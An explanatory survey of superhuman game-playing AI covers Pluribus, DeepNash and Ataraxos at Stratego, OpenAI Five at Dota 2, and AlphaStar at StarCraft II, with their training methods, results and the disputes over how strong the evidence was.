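With more than two players, following an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. For example, if several lemonade sellers each choose a place on a circular path and want to be as far apart as possible, any equal spacing is an equilibrium. But there are infinitely many such spacings, and if each seller picks a different one, they may end up next to each other. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only for Pluribus to beat professionals consistently.

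Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a 64-core server. It mostly followed the blueprint in the first betting round and searched in the later ones. Libratus had always searched to the end of the hand, but with six players this took too much computation, so Pluribus stopped earlier. Stopping early is risky, even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose player 1 secretly moves first and looks one move ahead, assuming that player 2 will play each move a third of the time. All three moves then seem to be worth zero, so player 1 might choose to always play rock, and player 2 could win every time by switching to paper. Pluribus reduced this danger by letting every player choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand at the point where the search stopped, so that a predictable strategy would score badly.

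| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Margin, thousandths of a big blind per hand | Processor time for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | Over 1.5 million core-hours |
| Libratus | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | About 15 million core-hours |
| Pluribus | 5 professionals at a table, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 | 12,400 core-hours |
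| Five copies of Pluribus | 2 professionals, one at a time | 10,000 | 33 | The same |

The margins can't be used to rank the programs, because the opponents and the number of players differed. Pluribus's blueprint would have cost about $144 in rented computing, far less than the other well-known game programs of the time. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown called Pluribus's results "a superhuman performance", but the evidence was thinner than for the two-player programs. The margin of 48 has a standard error of 25, so it is statistically significant under the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm chose but would narrowly miss significance under a two-sided test. The match with five copies of Pluribus separately supports the claim, though it included only two people.

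### Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the higher rank usually wins. DeepStack had to keep track of 1,326 possible hands, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways, so no program could keep a value for each one. Games can also last hundreds of moves, which DeepMind (2022) gave as another reason poker methods would not work.

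DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play and did not use search during games. An adjustment to the reward discouraged it from moving too far from a reference strategy. Once learning settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference and the process began again. In 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website, which DeepMind reported put it among the site's top three players of all time.

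In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues argue that DeepNash's games on Gravon were a weak test, because most strong players had already left the site and those who remained did not know that they were playing a program whose weaknesses they could look for. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they had a reason to be critical, but the championship games support their argument. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs and were told that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

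Their own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

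Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, using one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. CFR averages over past strategies to stop self-play from cycling. Ataraxos instead penalises strategies that are too far from random play. Early in training, the penalty is strong and the strategy changes in large steps, then the penalty and the steps shrink together. This damps the cycles enough for the latest strategy to play well without averaging.

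A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these predictions to generate a sample of plausible positions, so it does not need to consider every possible arrangement. It plays out its possible moves from these positions for up to 40 turns, then adjusts its move probabilities with one more learning step that applies only to the current decision.

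Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, which used 5.5 billion games, cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Faster software explains part of the difference, but Ataraxos also learned more from each game.

### What carried over to other games

The trained programs could play only the games they had learned, but Sokota and colleagues used the same methods to train new networks for three other games. The new networks beat three two-time world champions at Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. They also set new records for programs at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. These games are more varied than AlphaZero's three board games because they include cooperation as well as competition.

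Other researchers tried to combine the poker and Go methods. ReBeL, which Brown and three colleagues published in 2020, treats the players' shared beliefs about the hidden cards as part of the position, then learns by self-play and search much as AlphaZero does. It played two-player no-limit hold'em at a superhuman level with far less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs. Student of Games, from a team led by DeepStack's Schmid and Moravčík, also played chess and Go, though less well than AlphaZero. Both systems become impractical when a game has too many possible hidden states, as Stratego does.

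More recent programs have reached strong play in different ways. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) continued to use search in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) applied a standard reinforcement learning method to a real-time war game. After a week of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, but this program did not use CFR. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers had long assumed that algorithms based on game theory would clearly outperform general methods like this one when information is hidden.

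There is much less evidence that these methods are useful outside games. Zewe suggests business negotiations, cybersecurity and military manoeuvres as possible uses for Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build a fast and accurate simulator. Such a simulator is hard to build for a negotiation, because nobody has a complete list of possible moves or knows exactly what the other side wants.

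### Brown's account of poker and reasoning models

Brown has often said in talks that poker taught him the value of thinking time. By his account of the work that led to Libratus, letting a program think for about 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He later helped to develop o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

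Part of this story is easy to check. Libratus and Pluribus did rely on search during play. When Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, he announced that he wanted to make the methods he had studied in games more general, so he had made the connection more than a year before OpenAI released o1.

The figure of 100,000 is harder to confirm. In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm estimate that limiting the depth of the search cut the computing and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. But they were comparing limited search with searching to the end of the hand, as Libratus had done, rather than searching with not searching. They also wrote that measuring the effect of each improvement separately would have been too expensive.

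Thinking time helps more in some games than in others. In Go, search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues increased Ataraxos's thinking time from about 0.004 to 1.26 seconds per move, which added 123 points, enough to win about two games in three against the version without search. When they removed a term that kept the search close to the network's own strategy, Ataraxos played 362 points worse than with no search, because the search had become too specialized to the network's play and did badly against other opponents.

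Poker search and written reasoning also work differently. Libratus calculated strategies for a game whose rules and payoffs it had been given, while o1 was trained by reinforcement learning to write out useful steps. OpenAI has not published the full training method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes anything specific to poker. The general idea that more search helps was much older, since chess programmers had known for decades that their programs played better when they searched further. Poker programs had mostly worked out their strategies in advance, which may be why the effect of search struck Brown so strongly. His account is good evidence that poker influenced what he chose to work on at OpenAI, but not that o1 uses a technique from it.

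## Dota 2: known methods at much larger scale

Libratus and DeepStack used algorithms designed for games with hidden information. OpenAI tackled Dota 2, a much larger game of this kind, with a general reinforcement learning algorithm and an enormous amount of practice.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold and experience to make the hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the other team's base.

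### Why OpenAI chose the game

OpenAI chose Dota 2 partly for practical reasons. According to Synced (2018), its researchers looked through popular games on the streaming site Twitch and the game shop Steam. Dota 2 ran on Linux and had an interface that let a program read the game's state and send commands. It also had full-time professionals to play against.

OpenAI's scientific reason for choosing Dota 2 was that existing methods seemed unable to handle it. The team wanted a problem hard enough to force it to invent better tools, such as *hierarchical* reinforcement learning, in which a program plans in larger steps than single actions (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI (2018) also hoped that a system that could master such a game would be useful outside games, and said it would ultimately judge the project by its real-world applications.

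A typical Dota 2 game lasts 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). In that time their program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 in a game of Go. It had 8,000 to 80,000 actions to choose from on average, depending on the hero, compared with about 250 in Go. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. The game's software also runs far more slowly than a Go simulator, so searching ahead takes a lot of computing time, and OpenAI Five did not search at all.

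### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five used a *recurrent* network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, so it could account for things no longer in view. The network had about 159 million weights. Five identical copies ran at once, one for each hero. Each received almost the same input, plus a signal indicating which hero to control. The copies could not send each other messages.

The program learned by self-play. It played its latest version in 80 per cent of training games and an older version in the other 20 per cent, to guard against forgetting. It played an older version less often once the current one had beaten it.

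The learning algorithm was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which John Schulman and others at OpenAI had published in 2017. The team also considered evolutionary methods and Q-learning, the family that includes DQN, but PPO was the first to make progress.

After a stretch of play, PPO calculates an *advantage* A for each action, which is roughly how much better things went than the network's value estimate had predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The danger is that a few lucky or unlucky results will change a good policy too much, and the program will then gather its next experience with a bad one. PPO therefore compares the action's new probability with its old one, and maximises the average of

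min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A), where ρ = new probability / old probability

The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and a ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. OpenAI Five used an ε of 0.2. Suppose that the old policy attacked with probability 0.20 in some situation:

| Advantage of attacking | New probability | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped version | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
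| +2 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| +2 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

The program gains nothing by raising the probability of attacking above 0.24 if the attack went well, or by lowering it below 0.16 if the attack went badly. In the last row, other updates have made a bad action more likely, so the full penalty applies and training can still correct the mistake.

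The program also had to connect actions with results many minutes later. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead it considered rewards using the horizon H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and γ is the discount factor. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of only 13 seconds. OpenAI Five's horizon rose from one minute to 14 minutes during training. In a separate test, a trained version won more games after further training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes than with a horizon of 3 minutes.

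OpenAI Five used known algorithms and a very large amount of computing, although the team had expected to have to invent a new kind of algorithm. At its peak, the system used 1,536 graphics processors to update the network and drew on nearly three million time steps for each update. In the ten months to April 2019, it played about 45,000 years of Dota. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, a member of the team said that most of the work was engineering, and that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve.

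### What people supplied

The team behind OpenAI Five trained it with a *shaped reward*, which gave points for winning and also for things that good players generally try to do, such as collecting gold and destroying towers. Each hero received 5 points for a win and lost 1 for dying. Heroes earn more of the rewards other than winning late in the game, when they are powerful, so training might have neglected the opening. To prevent this, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Destroying a barracks, nominally worth 6 points, earned 2.16 after 20 minutes.

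Another setting, *team spirit*, determined how much the heroes shared their rewards:

r<sub>i</sub> = (1 − τ)g<sub>i</sub> + τḡ

Here g<sub>i</sub> is what hero i earned, ḡ is the team's average, and τ is the team spirit. If one hero earns 1 point and the others none, the average is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2. The researchers started with a low τ, which made it easier for each hero to learn which of its own actions had helped, and raised it to 1 over the course of training.

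In a small test without the shaped reward, the program still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but it needed much more practice. The shaped reward was therefore not essential for reasonably good play, but nobody tested whether the program could have reached championship level without it.

Hand-written rules decided which items and abilities each hero acquired, which items it kept ready for use, and what the courier that delivers items should do. In an April 2019 Reddit discussion started by nadipity, a member of the Dota team, a colleague said the program had learned to manage its ready items about as well as the rules did. The team went back to the rules because training had become unstable shortly before an important match. The only human game records OpenAI used were statistics on which items players usually bought, which helped vary purchases during training.

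The network received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible state of the game, instead of the screen image. Rendering images for every training game would have multiplied the computing needed, and the team wanted to study strategy more than vision. The numbers immediately gave the program information that a person has to find by moving the view and clicking, which is one reason players disputed whether the contest was fair.

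OpenAI also left out much of the game. The program could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and the team removed items that let a player control several units at once. The team had begun with heroes that seemed easy to learn, such as those that have simple abilities and fight from a distance. With 17 heroes, there are only 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five, so the program could estimate its chance of winning for each pair of teams and choose its heroes by minimax. Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher, pointed out that this would not work with all 117 heroes.

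Berner and colleagues found that using 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20 per cent, and suggested that a program trained with the larger set might reach a similar level with about 20 per cent more training. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the program played the new ones at about the level of the top 5 per cent of players, and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match. OpenAI did not know why. The short early test is therefore weak evidence that the same system would have mastered the whole game.

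### Surgery and Rerun

Valve, the game's publisher, kept changing the rules, and OpenAI's team kept adding inputs and actions. After each major change the old weights no longer fitted, so researchers would normally have trained a new network. Berner and colleagues instead developed methods, which they called *surgery*, for turning a trained network into one of a different shape that plays equally well.

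The simplest case is a new input. Suppose one unit in the network calculates 0.5x<sub>1</sub> − 0.2x<sub>2</sub>, and the team wants to add x<sub>3</sub>, the time until a useful object appears on the map. Surgery gives x<sub>3</sub> a weight of zero, so the result is the same as before. Further training can then change the weight if the information helps. For a whole layer with weights W, the new weights are

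Ŵ = [W  0], so that Ŵ[x; x<sub>new</sub>] = Wx

The team added units inside the network by giving them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The random weights kept the new units from all learning the same thing. The method did not work for the network's memory, because the memory's outputs feed back into it at the next step. The team doubled the memory's size using random weights small enough not to noticeably harm the program's play.

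Giving the network new actions required a different approach. One such action was buyback, which lets a player spend gold to revive a dead hero at once. When the team first transferred control of buyback from a script to the network, the network used it badly, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to games full of bad buybacks. The team then gave the network control of buyback in a gradually increasing share of training games.

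The team carried out more than 20 surgeries in ten months. It also trained a second program, Rerun, from random weights with the final version of the game and network, to see what a fresh start would have achieved. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five. It beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98 per cent of games and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

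Retraining for two months after each of 20 changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. This comparison overstates the time surgery saved, because the team would probably have made fewer changes without it. Surgery saved time while the design was changing, but it seems to have left the program weaker than one trained from scratch. Rerun, however, depended on what the team had learned during the original ten months.

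### The win over OG and the public trial

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional teams at The International, the game's world championship, in August 2018. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* that the program needed more training and that the team wanted to remove the remaining scripts. On April 13, 2019, the program beat OG, the reigning champions, two games to none, with some of the scripts still in place.

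OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much computing, which it said came from longer training. But the list of changes made during training shows that the team also doubled the network's memory three days after the second loss, which raised the number of weights from 44 million to 157 million. It later added inputs and actions, so the two results do not show how much of the improvement came from longer training.

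Two games are also a small sample. One ranking put OG only 11th in the world at the time, but Irpan thought this mattered little because the program had also beaten three other professional teams in private. After the match, OG's Johan Sundstein said the team could win at least one of five more games, and would win very reliably if it could play 50.

From April 18 to 21, OpenAI let the public play against the program. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4 per cent. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, winning 42 games between them. The program's wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some before play began. Most people who quit were probably losing or expected to lose, but a few may have had technical problems. Excluding the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent.

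Despite OpenAI Five's high average win rate, teams that found a successful plan could repeat it because the program did not learn during the trial, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. One team won ten games, which Canaan and colleagues say were consecutive. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) reports that many players found the program's strategy too fixed and its weaknesses therefore easy to exploit. The program relied heavily on large group fights. In the Reddit discussion, one player who had watched the human wins thought it reacted to what it could see but failed to anticipate hidden enemies. Sundstein had also noticed flaws in how it dealt with vision.

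These are players' impressions, and nobody ran a controlled test of which tactic worked. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that defeats ordinary game bots. He may be right, but four days of public play is a less thorough search for weaknesses than training a program to find them, which is how Wang and colleagues later beat KataGo.

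### What carried over

The trained program could play alongside people, although all its teammates in training had been copies of itself. It was still playing the same game, however. OpenAI retired the program after the public trial, and a team member explained on Reddit that it would fall further behind with every new version of Dota 2.

OpenAI had built its training system, *Rapid*, to work with any task that had a standard interface. Rapid runs many copies of a simulation and updates one network from all of them. The company's robotics team used the same method to train a separate network to turn a block with a robot hand. That network trained entirely in simulation and then worked on a physical robot.

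Both projects also randomised their simulations. An early one-on-one Dota program could beat other bots but struggled against people until the team varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training. The robotics team applied similar variations at the same time, to prepare its networks for the difference between a simulation and a real robot. It is therefore hard to argue that robotics took the idea from Dota.

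PPO became much better known for training language models from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and PPO adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, described in early 2022, and for the first version of ChatGPT later that year. Some later developers changed the algorithm. For example, GRPO, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps PPO's clipping but removes the network that estimates values.

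However, PPO was already public, with results on Atari games and simulated robots, almost a year before OpenAI Five's main training run began, so it did not come from the Dota project. Recurrent networks, self-play and shaped rewards were older still. Even surgery extended an earlier technique for enlarging a network without changing its output. The Dota project may have given OpenAI more confidence in PPO and more experience with it, but language researchers could have used the algorithm without the project.

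The project's more distinctive contribution was evidence about how this kind of learning scales. In early training, using eight times as much data for each update made learning about 2.5 times as fast, which saved months but used more computing in total. Learning slowed significantly when the network trained on experience that was even a few minutes old, and using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed. The results surprised OpenAI's own researchers, who had underestimated what existing algorithms could do. Berner and colleagues suggested that the same methods could master any zero-sum contest between two teams if a computer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once.

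## StarCraft II: training against a league of opponents

While OpenAI scaled up known methods for Dota 2, DeepMind worked on StarCraft II, a war game usually played by two people. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather the minerals and gas needed for buildings, soldiers and new technology. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. They see only what is near their own units, so they must send scouts to find out what the other side is building.

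### From bot contests to a "grand challenge"

Researchers had entered programs in StarCraft contests for years before DeepMind took up the game. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, Oriol Vinyals, who later co-led DeepMind's project, was on the Berkeley team that won the first annual competition in 2010. Vinyals had wondered about using machine learning then, but it was "just too early". Most of the competing bots followed hand-written rules. Some issued tens of thousands of commands a minute, but amateurs could still beat the best bots in 2017.

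DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced their collaboration in November 2016, eight months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI takes on its next challenge* (2016) presented StarCraft as the step after chess and Go. In *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals (2016) called the game "a useful bridge to the messiness of the real-world" and hoped that the skills it required could transfer to real tasks. Vinyals also wrote that programs would have to stay within human limits on actions per minute, since fast control does not necessarily show intelligence. The speed limit led to a long argument. Vinyals wrote that programs would ultimately play from pixels, but AlphaStar, the program DeepMind eventually built, received a list of units and their properties instead.

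DeepMind and Blizzard released tools for StarCraft II research in 2017. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) called the game a "new grand challenge" and described defeating top human players as a long-term objective. The tools included recordings of human games and seven mini-games that each isolated one skill, such as moving a single soldier to a beacon. Standard reinforcement learning methods reached about the level of a novice on the mini-games but made no significant progress on the full game. The program in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) outscored a human grandmaster on four of the seven mini-games.

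AlphaStar learned the full game starting from human play, rather than progressing through these simpler scenarios, which Vinyals had described as a curriculum. Its network design was similar to that of the 2018 program.

### Why self-play can go in circles

StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) illustrates this with three Protoss units. In simplified terms, Stalkers beat Void Rays, Immortals beat Stalkers, and Void Rays beat Immortals, which cannot hit aircraft. A program that trains only against its latest version might switch from Void Rays to Stalkers, then to Immortals, then back to Void Rays.

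*Fictitious self-play* avoids this by drawing opponents evenly from all past versions. But the program then spends many games on opponents it always beats, and can neglect a rare strategy that always beats it. Suppose it always beats 99 past versions and always loses to one. Its average win rate is already 99 per cent, so fixing the weakness would raise the average by only one point, but a person who discovers the winning strategy can use it in every game.

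AlphaStar's developers therefore made difficult opponents more likely. If x<sub>B</sub> is the learner's chance of beating past player B, the probability of drawing B is

P(B) = f(x<sub>B</sub>) / Σ<sub>C</sub> f(x<sub>C</sub>)

The usual choice was f(x) = (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>, where a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. For learners that were losing too often, the team used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the same strength. With made-up win rates and p = 2, the draw looks like this:

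| Past player | Learner's chance of winning | Even draw | Favouring hard opponents | Favouring close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| B | 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| C | 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

In the example with 100 past players, the rule that favours hard opponents would have the learner play every game against the one player it cannot beat.

### Imitation first, then the league

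Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, began by training a network for each race to predict what people did in 971,000 recorded games between players ranked in the top 22 per cent. At each step, AlphaStar has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices, because it decides what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. Each network received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings they made. After extra training on 16,000 wins from games at a very high level, the imitation networks ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

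The networks then improved by reinforcement learning. They received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with none of the points for gold or towers that OpenAI Five received. To keep them close to human play, the team penalized a network throughout training when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a strategy sampled from the human recordings.

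This guidance was meant to help the program discover strategies that trial and error can miss. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. It then learns to avoid aircraft before it can find out how good they are.

During training, the part of the network that estimated the value of a position also received information about the opponent's units, including hidden ones. This made it much better at estimating whether an action had helped. In one test against fixed opponents, a program trained this way won 82 per cent of its games, compared with 22 per cent for one trained without the extra information. The policy, the part that chose actions, never received this information, so AlphaStar did not need it when it played people.

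Twelve networks learned at the same time, and each regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a new opponent. They had three different jobs:

| Learner | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% self-play; 50% all past players, favouring hard ones; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
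| Main exploiter (one per race) | The current main agents; if it wins under 20% of games, half its games are against their past versions | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter (two per race) | All past players, favouring hard ones | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

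Only the main agents had to become good all-round players. A main exploiter could succeed with a single trick that worked against them, even if it would lose to every other agent. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by attacking a particular weakness. League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Resetting exploiters to the imitation network made them more likely to find new tricks instead of refining old ones.

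In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with the team, showed a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall. Vinyals credited this especially to the exploiters, which would have slipped through any gap. The league trained for 44 days and grew to almost 900 players.

### What the human games and the exploiters contributed

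Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human data in a smaller experiment that used one map, only Protoss, and no exploiters. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts has 0, the game's "very easy" bot has 418, and its "elite" bot has 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
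| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was far weaker than the "very easy" bot. The table also shows that starting by imitating humans was not enough. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, and repeatedly pulling the program back towards human play added another 380.

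This is almost the opposite of the result with AlphaGo Zero, which did better without human games. However, the StarCraft experiment stopped after 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at the speed of the main training run. Human data made an enormous difference at that scale, but the experiment cannot show how far a program could get without it given much more time. DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

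The same experiments tested ways of choosing opponents. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and a mixture of self-play and difficult past players reached 1,540. But the lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46 per cent for plain self-play and 71 per cent for the mixture, so the forgetting was almost invisible in the ordinary rating. Adding main exploiters raised the mixture's rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

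### The January 2019 matches

DeepMind announced on January 24, 2019 that an early version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), the month before, each by five games to none. Both sides played Protoss in every game, always on the same map. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg. AlphaStar also used a different network for each game, so neither player could look for one opponent's weaknesses over several games.

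In those ten games, AlphaStar could follow everything its units could see across the whole map. A person sees one screenful in detail and has to move the camera to see another. For a live game on the day of the announcement, DeepMind used a new version that also had to move the camera, and MaNa won.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for the loss. AlphaStar may have struggled with the camera, needed more training, or had obvious flaws all along that MaNa had now learned to exploit. The new version had trained for only seven days, and networks with about that much training had lost 94 per cent of their practice games against the ones that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa therefore leans towards the first two explanations, but a single game cannot settle the question, and MaNa did win by repeatedly exploiting AlphaStar's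 failure to manage its units sensibly.

### The argument about speed and precision

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* announcement (January 2019) reported that the program averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about a third of a second to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's total, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

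The averages were misleading because people and AlphaStar were fast at different times. Korzekwa found in the recordings that MaNa's busiest moments came early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and a building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where nearly every action counted. In 15 games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute during combat, measured over five seconds, and none clearly exceeded 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa.

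AlphaStar also controlled its units more precisely than human players. *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (Madan, 2020) gives the example of Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance. AlphaStar let the Stalkers in the front row take damage, then moved them to the back just before they died. People use this tactic too, but less accurately. Madan suggests comparing such programs with people who are allowed to slow the game down, which would test the programs' strategy without requiring superhuman dexterity from their opponents.

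Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided the matches, though it was hard to be sure. DeepMind's averages were not enough to show that better decisions had won them.

DeepMind later found that a speed limit could help a program learn. In the smaller experiment, doubling the final limit on actions lowered AlphaStar's rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster programs spent more of their training perfecting their control of units and less on learning varied strategies. Wünsch had also said that before the limits, AlphaStar often relied on one kind of unit and a single perfectly executed attack.

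### Grandmaster level, but not world champion

The final version had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. Wünsch thought the conditions were fair, but he was not an independent judge, since he was on the team and co-wrote the paper. Over the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's European server against people who had opted in to the experiment. After 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games, so DeepMind began switching accounts.

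In its last 90 games, AlphaStar won 25 of 30 as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 put it at Grandmaster level with all three races and above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players. Its average rate of effective actions was slightly higher than its opponents', but its fastest bursts were slower.

AlphaStar ranked high among 90,000 players, but many could still have been better. To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to Wünsch's recent games and got 6,334, higher than any of AlphaStar's ratings. By their formula, the Protoss network would have won about 46 per cent of games against a player with that rating, and the Zerg network about 19 per cent. Wünsch was not the world champion, and AlphaStar never played the champion under these conditions. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs, told Scientific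 American that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level" and remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

The anonymous games were a poor test of that vulnerability because few opponents had a reason to look for a weakness or a chance to use it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Korzekwa watched recordings of games that players believed AlphaStar had played, and saw it trap itself inside its own base and keep using tactics that were failing. Training against the exploiters had made AlphaStar more robust but had not removed such basic mistakes.

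### What other researchers could reuse

AlphaStar's networks were specialized for the game they had learned. When Blizzard changed the set of maps a few weeks before the final test, DeepMind had AlphaStar play only on the four maps that remained from the old set of seven, rather than retrain it. The method was more general. Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun that a university could probably reproduce the results if it used its resources well.

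In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, first copied AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale. They used 144 graphics processors and over 13,000 processor cores, but processed training data at only about a thirtieth of DeepMind's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used very few kinds of units. Limited computing power was probably only part of the cause, since the program played only Zerg against Zerg, which gave it less variety to learn from.

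Han and colleagues got better results by adding more human knowledge. They trained six extra imitation networks, each on games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. They also wrote rules for situations that any player would understand from the instructions, such as which unit to build against a certain kind of aircraft. Another new type of exploiter continued from an earlier version that was slightly weaker than the main agent, instead of starting over each time.

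After 57 days of training, their program beat two Master-level players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. These results are not comparable with AlphaStar's because the program played on only one map and did not have to use a camera. They show that league training worked outside DeepMind, but that it was sensitive to scale and needed more human help when computing was limited.

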